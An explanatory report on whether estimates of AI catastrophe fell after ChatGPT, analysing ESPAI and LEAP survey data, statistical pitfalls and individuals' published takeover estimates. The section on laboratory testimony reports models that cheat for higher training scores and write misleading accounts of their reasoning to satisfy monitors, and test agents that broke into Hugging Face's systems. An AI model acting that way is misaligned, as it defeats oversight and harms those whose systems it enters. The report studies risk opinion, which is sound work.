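# How Common Lowered Estimates of AI Catastrophe Were After ChatGPT

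## What a lowered estimate is and how one could tell whether it was common

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some well-known writers and researchers said that such a catastrophe now looked less likely to them. Their reason, roughly, was that ChatGPT and its successors are steerable, meaning that they follow instructions and developers can train them towards wanted behaviour. The physicist Greg Kestin, moderating a public event at Harvard in March 2026, raised a version of this argument, that large language models may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026)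 describes the exchange. Other people became more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Public statements don't settle how many people raised or lowered their estimates. Changing one's mind about AI catastrophe is a reason to write an essay, while having the same 5% estimate before and after ChatGPT is not. To find out what was typical, one has to look at groups of people who gave numbers whether or not their estimates had changed.

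A downward revision is an estimate that is lower than an earlier one by the same person or group for the same event. This definition is hard to apply because people use the same words for different events, and surveys often reach different people each time.

### Which catastrophe

*Extinction* is the narrowest event, though even it needs a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks set it at fewer than 5,000 surviving humans. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list of surveys from AI Impacts, quotes a press report that loosely calls this same event an "existential catastrophe". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers and rejects defining the term as human extinction. Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Extinction of the human species* (2025) repeats, also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent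 life's potential for desirable development. That would cover a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and some dystopias in which nobody dies early.

*Permanent disempowerment* is one kind of existential catastrophe that leaves survivors. It appears in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among machine learning researchers who had published at a leading AI conference or journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, in which some respondents gave a probability for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An outcome in which people live on but can never again overrule the machines that run the world plausibly fits that description, though it does not count as extinction.

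*"Extremely bad" outcomes* is a vaguer phrase from another ESPAI question. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because extinction is only an example, a respondent who fears a permanent worldwide dictatorship could reasonably put it in the same category. Grace and colleagues noticed that the answers were close to those on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions, which might mean that most respondents had such outcomes in mind.

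*The death of 10% of humanity* is the event used in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and members of the public. The event is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. At today's population that is over 800 million deaths. This event isn't necessarily more probable than the others, because it overlaps with them only in part. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest free to rebuild would count as a 10% catastrophe but not as extinction or permanent disempowerment, while a permanent takeover that killed no one would count only as disempowerment.

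Surveys of safety researchers, who work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, have used an even broader wording. One asked for the probability that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger's write-up of that survey, remarked that people should give especially high probabilities when a question compares the future with its maximum potential, since humans are unlikely to set things up perfectly.

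People call all of these "doom" in conversation. After listing the estimates of eleven prominent people, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the word can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. A list like that is poor evidence that anyone revised their estimate. A researcher who gives 20% for disempowerment in one interview and 5% for extinction in the next may not have changed their mind.

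Deadlines and conditions matter as much as the event. One ESPAI question about extinction or disempowerment has no deadline, and another adds "within the next 100 years". A third asks about a particular cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems. The "extremely bad" question takes HLMI for granted, while a question with a deadline leaves open whether such machines will arrive in time. If the catastrophe in question requires such machines, the two kinds of estimate are connected in a simple way:

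P(catastrophe by the deadline) = P(HLMI by the deadline) × P(catastrophe by the deadline, given HLMI by then)

Suppose someone starts with 50% for the first factor and 20% for the second, which makes 10%. After seeing ChatGPT, they decide that AI is coming sooner and is easier to steer than they had thought. They move to 80% and 15%, which makes 12%. They might write that steerable models have reassured them, even though their estimate with a deadline has gone up. A survey that asks only for the product can therefore miss a real change of opinion about steerability.

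### Median, mean and tail share

Surveys summarise a group's estimates in three main ways. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, or halfway between the middle two if the number of respondents is even. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents. The tail share is the share of respondents who give the bad outcome a probability of 10% or more.

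Here is an invented group of ten, who answer the same question twice. The figures are percentages.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| Second answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 30 |

Three people, G, I and J, have become less worried. The mean falls from 12% to 8%. The tail share falls from 40% to 30% because G's estimate has dropped below the threshold. The median stays at 5% because nobody in the middle has changed their estimate.

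Most of the fall in the mean comes from J, though a reader who saw only the mean might conclude that the whole group had become a third less worried. If J had gone from 60% to 20% and no one else had changed their estimate, the mean would still have dropped to 8%, but the tail share would have stayed at 40%. The tail share can also mislead, because it changes when someone moves from 10% to 9% but not when J moves from 60% to 30%.

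A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, which is why people like it for questions of this kind. But it can also miss small changes, because respondents favour round numbers. Someone whose private estimate falls from 6% to 4.5% may well write "5%" both times. If a large part of the group gives the same round number, many small shifts in opinion can leave the median unchanged.

### The same people or new people

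In the table, the same ten people answered twice, a design called a panel. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, in which AI Impacts puts the same questions to a fresh sample of researchers each time. This design is good for tracking a field as its membership changes, and the organisers don't have to find the same people again. But it can't be used to count individual revisions, because most respondents have no earlier answer to compare.

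Suppose that J ignores the second invitation, a newcomer, K, answers 5%, and everyone else repeats their first answer. The mean drops from 12% to 6.5% and the tail share from 40% to 30%, while the median stays at 5%. It looks as if the pessimists lowered their estimates, but no one has revised anything. This is a composition effect, a change in the average caused by a change in who answered.

Even without a composition effect, a cross-section gives only the balance of movement. Write *d* for the share of people who cross the 10% line downwards between two rounds and *u* for the share who cross it upwards. Then

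fall in the tail share = *d* − *u*

A fall of ten points could mean that one person in ten crossed downwards and nobody crossed upwards. It could also mean that three in ten crossed downwards and two in ten crossed upwards, in which case lowered estimates were fairly common and raised ones nearly as common. A panel can distinguish these cases because it measures the share who went down (*d*) separately from the share who went up (*u*).

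The Harvard event shows on a small scale that a group's average can rise while some of its members revise downwards. Kestin and his co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the evening's speaker, polled the audience before and after a talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction. They received 129 answers before the talk and 113 after it, and could match 89 people who had answered both times. Among those 89, the mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same answer band. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the question about language models trained on human data may have carried more weight with experts, though they call the evidence weak, and it rests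 on only two people. The study measured the effect of one evening on people who had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, not how people responded to ChatGPT.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a larger example from the LEAP panel, though on a different question. It compares forecasts of how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale whose top level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The experts' mean rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. A technology can have an enormous impact without doing harm, so these forecasts don't measure the risk of catastrophe, but estimates of that risk probably also moved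 in both directions at the same time.

Panels have weaknesses too. People drop out, and those who stay may care more about the subject than those who leave. A panel also has to start before the event whose effect it measures, and few people in the summer of 2022 knew they should start one.

### What each answer predicts

If lowered estimates were widespread after ChatGPT, median estimates should have fallen. Machine learning researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters started from very different estimates, but an argument that moved typical members of the field should have lowered the median in several of these groups.

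If mainly the most worried people lowered their estimates, means and tail shares should fall while medians stay the same, as in the table of ten. A composition effect, in which the most worried people stop answering, would produce the same pattern, so you can't tell from the pattern alone whether they changed their minds.

If the people who publicly lowered their estimates were a vocal minority, their revisions should not be detectable in medians, means or tail shares. If one respondent in fifty lowered their estimate by 20 points, the group's mean would fall by 0.4 points. With 600 respondents and a standard deviation of 20 points, the sampling error of the mean is about 0.8 points, so a fall of that size would be too small to detect. Stable results are therefore compatible with some real revisions, and with large revisions in opposite directions that cancel out, but not with a widespread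 fall that nothing offset, unless the changes were too small to show up in round numbers.

None of these patterns identifies a cause, and most surveys record respondents' estimates but not their reasons. Grace and colleagues point out that the year before their 2023 survey included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation. A respondent could have become less worried because language models seemed steerable, or because governments had begun to pay attention.

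### Measurements before and after November 2022

The available measurements sit awkwardly around ChatGPT's release. ESPAI has rounds on both sides with the same core questions, but draws a new sample each time. LEAP goes back to the same people, but began in 2025. The main measurements are these:

- **2016:** AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI.
- **2019:** Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the question about HLMI's long-run outcomes to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences.
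- **2021:** Bensinger published his survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) covered 75 safety and governance researchers, and asked which scenarios were likeliest without asking for the overall probability.
- **2022:** Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
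- **12 June to 3 August 2022:** AI Impacts ran the second ESPAI.
- **June to October 2022:** Superforecasters and experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, whose results the organisers presented in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT appeared.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **July 2023:** The polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
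- **5 to 24 October 2023:** AI Impacts ran the third ESPAI, and a fourth followed in 2024.
- **Summer 2025:** LEAP put its first questions to its panel.
- **19 May to 10 June 2026:** LEAP asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.
- **September 2026:** CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* presented a poll of the American public.
- **November 2026:** Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey of AI researchers.

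Alongside these dated surveys, the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold let their users change their forecasts on any day they like.

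## Individuals who publicly lowered or raised their estimates

The most direct way to look for changed minds is to find people who have stated their estimate in public more than once. There are surprisingly few. Plenty of well-known people have given one number, or a warning without a number, and some of those who gave two numbers were answering different questions. Four people whose names come up in this debate have an earlier and a later figure:

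| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Same event? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | About 33% for human extinction (March 2023) | 20% for AI eliminating humanity (around 2026) | Nearly |
| Quintin Pope, AI researcher | 5% for "doom" (2023) | 1% for human extinction from AI (November 2023) | Unclear |
| Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher | 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 (2021) | Over 10% (apparently 2022) | Yes, but before ChatGPT |
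| Paul Christiano, AI researcher | 22% for an AI takeover at any time (2023) | About 10% for an AI takeover within a year (November 2026) | No |

No pair of estimates in the table includes one from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and one from after it. Alexander's pair comes closest to showing a downward revision that ChatGPT and its successors could have caused, but his earlier estimate dates from three and a half months after the release.

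### Lower estimates

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, first put the risk of human extinction at about 33%, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), though he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs powerful enough to get rid of humanity will want to. He means AIs that people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping, so wanting to do it is more or less the same as doing it. He calls the 20% his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for probability of doom.

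Some of Alexander's optimism comes from language models, which he finds "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". They seem to have already learned the full complexity of human values, which people once feared nobody could teach a machine. He thinks this knowledge can be put to use through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI model grades another's answers and training favours those with high grades. He is also encouraged by research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others, because good behaviour may spread in the same way.

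Alexander makes the argument from steerability, and his estimate has gone down, but he doesn't say that the argument is why. He makes it while discussing a different estimate, a 50% risk if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives led them. His lower estimate of 20% takes their current efforts into account. His main argument for it is that AI systems may themselves solve the alignment problem, which is getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, before any AI becomes unstoppable.

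It's also hard to know how much to rely on the 20% estimate. Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in AI development, and he notes that accounting for that chance with simple arithmetic would lower his estimate to about 12%. He stays at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because he rounds. He concedes that he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

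Whether his estimate rose or fell depends on which event is being estimated. If AI does not wipe humanity out, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values controlling the AI. If that means 30% of the remaining 80%, it adds 24 points to his 20% for extinction, making 44% for an existential catastrophe of any kind. Comparing that with his 33% from 2023 would show a rise.

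It is less certain that Pope lowered his estimate. In 2023 he published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Participants in online discussions of Pope's views gave his estimate of doom as 5%, and one of them said that Pope had brought their own estimate down a lot. In November 2023 Pope and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, arguing that AI is easy to control. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, summarises their essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope could have held both estimates at once if his "doom" included futures in which people survive without any power. The 1% is also a joint figure, so it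 may not be exactly Pope's own estimate.

Less famous people have also recorded revisions. One forum contributor, who wrote about OpenAI's internal priorities, went from 85% to 70%, mainly because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had said publicly that they were worried, the public had taken warnings better than expected, and the big laboratories were acknowledging the danger. Progress in alignment research was a smaller reason. Another, who was about to join the British government's AI Safety Institute, went from around 30% to around 25% because GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, had made governments take AI seriously. Both became less worried largely because other people had become more worried, rather than because chatbots had behaved well. A third went from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years and described the change as one of "vibes".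 A blogger whose estimate depended on eleven separate claims changed some of their probabilities and, as a result, rose from about 3% to about 17% in a year.

### Higher estimates

Carlsmith is the only person in the table who plainly raised an estimate for one fixed event. His 2021 report on power-seeking AI multiplies six probabilities. They are the chances that people can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 (65%), that they have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%), that some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways (65%), that this ends with humanity permanently disempowered (40%), and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%):

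0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Steerable language models are mostly relevant to the 40% assigned to the difficulty of building safe systems. Someone who halved that figure after using ChatGPT would get a total of about 2.6%. Faster progress could raise the total to at most 7.9%, even if the technology were certain to arrive by 2070. To get above 10%, Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other five factors. He seems to have made this change before ChatGPT existed, in which case it can't be a response to it.

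In a later essay, Carlsmith says he now puts less weight on his gut, which had been comparatively sceptical about doom. He argues that anyone who can predict that a much more capable AI will frighten them when it arrives should be frightened already. Someone who follows this advice raises their estimate early and has no change to announce when that AI comes out, whereas someone who waits to see it changes their mind publicly, even if both end up at the same estimate.

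Christiano's case stands out partly because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make language models steerable. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15 percentage points for AI systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those AIs build. He also put the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, from any cause, within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete at 46%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% the next without having learned anything new.

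By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, and was giving the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. He said his most important claim was that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge as humans are today, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. In a podcast interview the following week, Patel asked him for a number (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano answered that the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

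Christiano gave recent events as his reason. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also told his Toronto audience that the past three to six months had been "extremely alarming" and looked roughly as he would expect the run-up to something really bad to look.

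Christiano has clearly become more worried about the near future. He told Patel that a hypothetical risk "at some point in the future" had turned into a severe one over the next six to twelve months. It is less clear whether he now thinks a takeover is more likely overall, since a 10% chance within a year is consistent with a 22% chance at any time. His figures for a world that takes no precautions have also hardly changed. In 2023 he said that AI systems built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over, instead of 15%, if nobody made any effort to prevent it. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives his new figure as close to 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. The outlet is not a strong source, and "no effort" may not mean the same as "no proactive steps". If the two figures are comparable, the main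 change is that he expects the risk sooner.

One calculation does suggest a rise. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover means a risk of at least 30% once superintelligence exists. That is higher than 22%, though by his own account such numbers are too rough for the difference to mean much.

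Hinton and Bengio both began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023. This doesn't necessarily mean that their opinions had changed, since people can worry for years before they say so. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the Toronto lectures, where Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He did not give a probability there that readers could compare with an earlier one.

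### People with one known view

Other names often appear in this debate as evidence of a trend, when all they show is that the person holds a low or a high view:

- **Nora Belrose** put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% in November 2023, together with Pope.
- **Matthew Barnett** is a sceptic. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the subject does not contain the evidence that its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would lead one to expect. They give this as an objection to the case for doom, without saying that they used to accept it.
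- **Evan Hubinger**, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a chance of over 10% in September 2026 that AI will kill all humans within the next decade, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.
- **Alex Turner**, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the ten-year chance of AI killing humanity at one in three in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) adds that he thought it depended on "what we do next".

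Hubinger and Turner gave their estimates about six weeks apart, for much the same event over the same period. The change in the figure came from a change of expert, but someone who followed only the headlines might have thought that experts' estimates had tripled that autumn.

### Testimony from inside the laboratories

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The article reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources described models that cheat to get higher scores in training and write misleading accounts of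 their own reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Testimony like this is useful for understanding why people worry. The staff have seen models that outsiders have not, and the behaviour that worries them directly concerns whether models can be steered. Polite answers from a chatbot are reassuring about one kind of risk, but an agent that hides its reasoning is alarming because it raises another. Because the article has so many sources, it is also good evidence that more than a few eccentrics are worried.

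It doesn't show how many employees share the worry, because "many" is not a count and the two companies employ thousands of people. It also contains no estimates of AI catastrophe. An engineer might oppose releasing a model because criminals would use it to break into computers, without thinking extinction any more likely than before.

Opinion inside the companies may have changed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the laboratories about how to scale up safely. But this is one person's impression of other people's opinions, and it concerns how to proceed more than how likely a catastrophe is.

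Fortune (2026), reporting on the resignation of an Anthropic researcher in September, quotes the view that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Even if this is right, it doesn't show that people grow more worried as they are promoted. Some people joined AI companies early because they were worried about AI, and they would now be senior and concerned without having changed their minds.

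### Why public statements can't measure how common revisions were

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 40 lower their estimates after ChatGPT, 80 raise theirs and 880 keep theirs the same. One in four of those who lowered their estimates writes about it, but only one in eight of those who raised them does. A reader who collects every public statement will find ten people who lowered their estimates and ten who raised them. The field will seem to be in upheaval and evenly divided, although 88% of its members did not change their estimates and twice as many raised them as lowered them.

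More generally, if *d* and *u* are the shares of people who went down and up, and *p* and *q* are the chances that a fall and a rise respectively become public, then

public falls ÷ public rises = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*u* × *q*)

Nobody knows *p* or *q*, so the left-hand side gives little information about *d* and *u*. Finding more statements doesn't help, because they are selected in the same way. Organisers of forecasting studies can at least question people who have nothing new to say. Some participants in these studies also report their own changes.

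Whether a changed estimate becomes public can depend on chance. Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* because he had a minor quarrel with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs. Without that quarrel, the table might not include its clearest fall. Someone whose estimates changed in the same way, but who had no blog and no such quarrel, would have left no public record.

Which estimates get publicity also depends on fame and on what makes news. Between 11 and 18 November 2026, Gibbs, Wells, Field, Patel, Constantin and EconoTimes all published pieces about Christiano's warnings. His place on OpenAI's board made his opinion newsworthy, but it isn't evidence that his opinion is typical. Constantin notes that Christiano admitted few people shared his view on halting work to improve AI training algorithms. A little-known safety researcher who went from 20% to 10% in the same week would probably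 have received almost no attention.

Alexander ran into this difficulty in March 2023, when he listed other people's estimates beside his own. They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, with Christiano at 10–20%. Christiano's own list from the same year gave 46%, which could make it look as though his estimate had more than doubled, but he was probably answering a broader question. Alexander's list also made it look as though everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below. He knew this was false, but he had trouble thinking of other pessimists whom his readers would know and who had given a number in public.

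## Machine learning researchers' answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

ESPAI collects estimates from machine learning researchers whether or not they have changed their minds. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the second round in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the third in October 2023, with mostly identical questions. Respondents in 2023 gave clearly lower answers than those in 2022 to one question about catastrophe, but almost the same answers to two questions more directly about extinction.

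### Who took part

| Round | Dates | People contacted | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, for which the researchers contacted everyone who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For the second round, AI Impacts contacted only a random half of the people who had published at those conferences, because another team was surveying the rest. The third round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and had almost four times as many respondents as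 the second. The wider pool may have included people with different opinions, so differences in the results could reflect the new sample rather than a change in the field.

Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalls that the 2016 invitations described the topic only as progress in the field and offered money for responding, so people found out about the extinction question once they had started. An email that mentioned extinction would have attracted people who already worried about it. In 2023 AI Impacts first offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

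To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions. Because the selection was random, any difference between the answers to two wordings in the same round must be due to the wording or to chance. Randomisation doesn't help with comparisons between rounds, because each round had a fresh sample.

The 2022 round was the one exception to using only fresh samples. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 round or a related survey in 2019, so that they could compare the same people's answers over time. That comparison ended in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

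### The wording of the four questions

Everyone who got far enough in the survey saw the general question about long-run outcomes. It asks respondents to assume that HLMI, meaning machines that outperform human workers at every task, "will at some point exist". They then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity "in the long run", the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

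The other three questions share a frame. Each opens with "What probability do you put on", names a cause, and continues with "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows:

- **The AI-advances question** gives the cause as "future AI advances".
- **The loss-of-control question** gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
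- **The 100-year question** repeats the AI-advances question and adds "within the next 100 years".

Each respondent saw at most one of these three questions. The first two date from 2022. Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that she added them because "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous, and respondents might have been using it for merely disastrous outcomes. The 100-year question was new in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

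Only the general question is conditional on HLMI existing, so respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist can give low answers to the other three for that reason alone. Those three also cover catastrophes caused by less capable AI.

### The fall in the general question

The 2022 figures in the table below are from AI Impacts' page on that year's survey, and the 2023 figures are from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). There were 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

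| Outcome of HLMI | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

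The median probability given to the worst outcome was 5% in all three rounds. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of answers at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

These drops are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the ten-point drop in the tail share is about 4.5 points. The margin on the five-point drop in the mean would be just over two points even if the answers were as widely spread as those to the extinction questions.

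Grace and colleagues accurately describe the change as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but the worst outcome lost five points while the best lost only one, which is small enough to be chance. Most of the difference went to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral", which gained three points each. The two bad outcomes together fell from 31% to 27%. If the 2023 respondents had simply been more moderate people, reluctant to put much weight on extreme outcomes, the best outcome should have lost more.

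The mean fell mainly because very high answers became rarer. If one respondent in ten had gone from 10% to 5%, the tail share would have dropped by ten points, as it did, but the mean by only half a point. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that in 2022, 9% of respondents put the worst outcome at 50% or more. They alone contributed at least 4.5 points to the mean of 14%. In 2023, only about one respondent in ten gave 25% or more. Either some very worried researchers had become less worried or fewer of them had answered.

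The median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell. In 2022 that share was 48%, and another three in a hundred would have raised the median to 10%. In 2023 it would have taken another thirteen in a hundred.

Researchers became more pessimistic about HLMI between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so some of the fall in pessimism in 2023 may have reversed that change. Over those six years, the share of respondents who put the worst outcome at 50% or more tripled from 3%, and the median for "extremely good" halved from 20%. The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three surveys, so comparing only those medians misses both the rise and the fall in pessimism.

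Respondents were still uncertain despite giving lower answers for extinction. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave the best outcome at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts remarked that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together".

### Almost no change in the direct questions

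If researchers had come to think extinction less likely, they should also have given lower answers when the question was about extinction itself. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the figures for both years:

| Question | Answers 2022 | Mean 2022 | Median 2022 | Answers 2023 | Mean 2023 | Median 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
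| Loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

One mean rose by half a point and the other fell by about one point. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, and the 2022 samples were so small that the margins of error are wide:

- AI advances: +0.5 points, give or take 3.8
- Loss of control: −1.1 points, give or take 4.5
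- Both questions combined: −0.2 points, give or take 2.9

A two-point fall could easily have gone unnoticed, but a five-point fall, as large as the one in the general question, would be very hard to reconcile with the combined result.

It isn't obvious why answers to the general question followed a different pattern. One possible reason is that its five answers must add up to 100%, so a researcher who starts to expect a mixed or modest effect from HLMI has to move points to the middle outcomes from the others. The direct questions don't have this constraint. Another possibility is that some respondents became less worried about HLMI but more worried about the weaker systems that would come before it, and so lowered their answer to the general question but not to the others.

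A third possibility is that respondents took "extremely bad" to include more than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and had become less worried about other outcomes, such as a worldwide dictatorship. But then the general question should get higher answers than the direct ones, since it covers more outcomes. In 2023, the mean answer was only 9% for everything "extremely bad", compared with 16.2% for AI causing extinction or something similar. This gap of about seven points is larger than the five-point fall between the rounds, and some of it must come from how people respond to the two formats.

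The fall could still be real, because a question format that lowers answers by the same amount every year doesn't affect comparisons of the same question across rounds. But the format does make "researchers' estimate of extinction fell from 14% to 9%" a bad summary. A question that didn't mention extinction only as an example, and didn't make people divide up 100%, had a mean of about 16% both times.

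In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a higher median probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. After the 2022 round, AI Impacts suggested that the cause might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions, or the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general category it belongs to. The 2023 round had several times as many answers, and the means still differed by about three percentage points, with a margin of error of just over two, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

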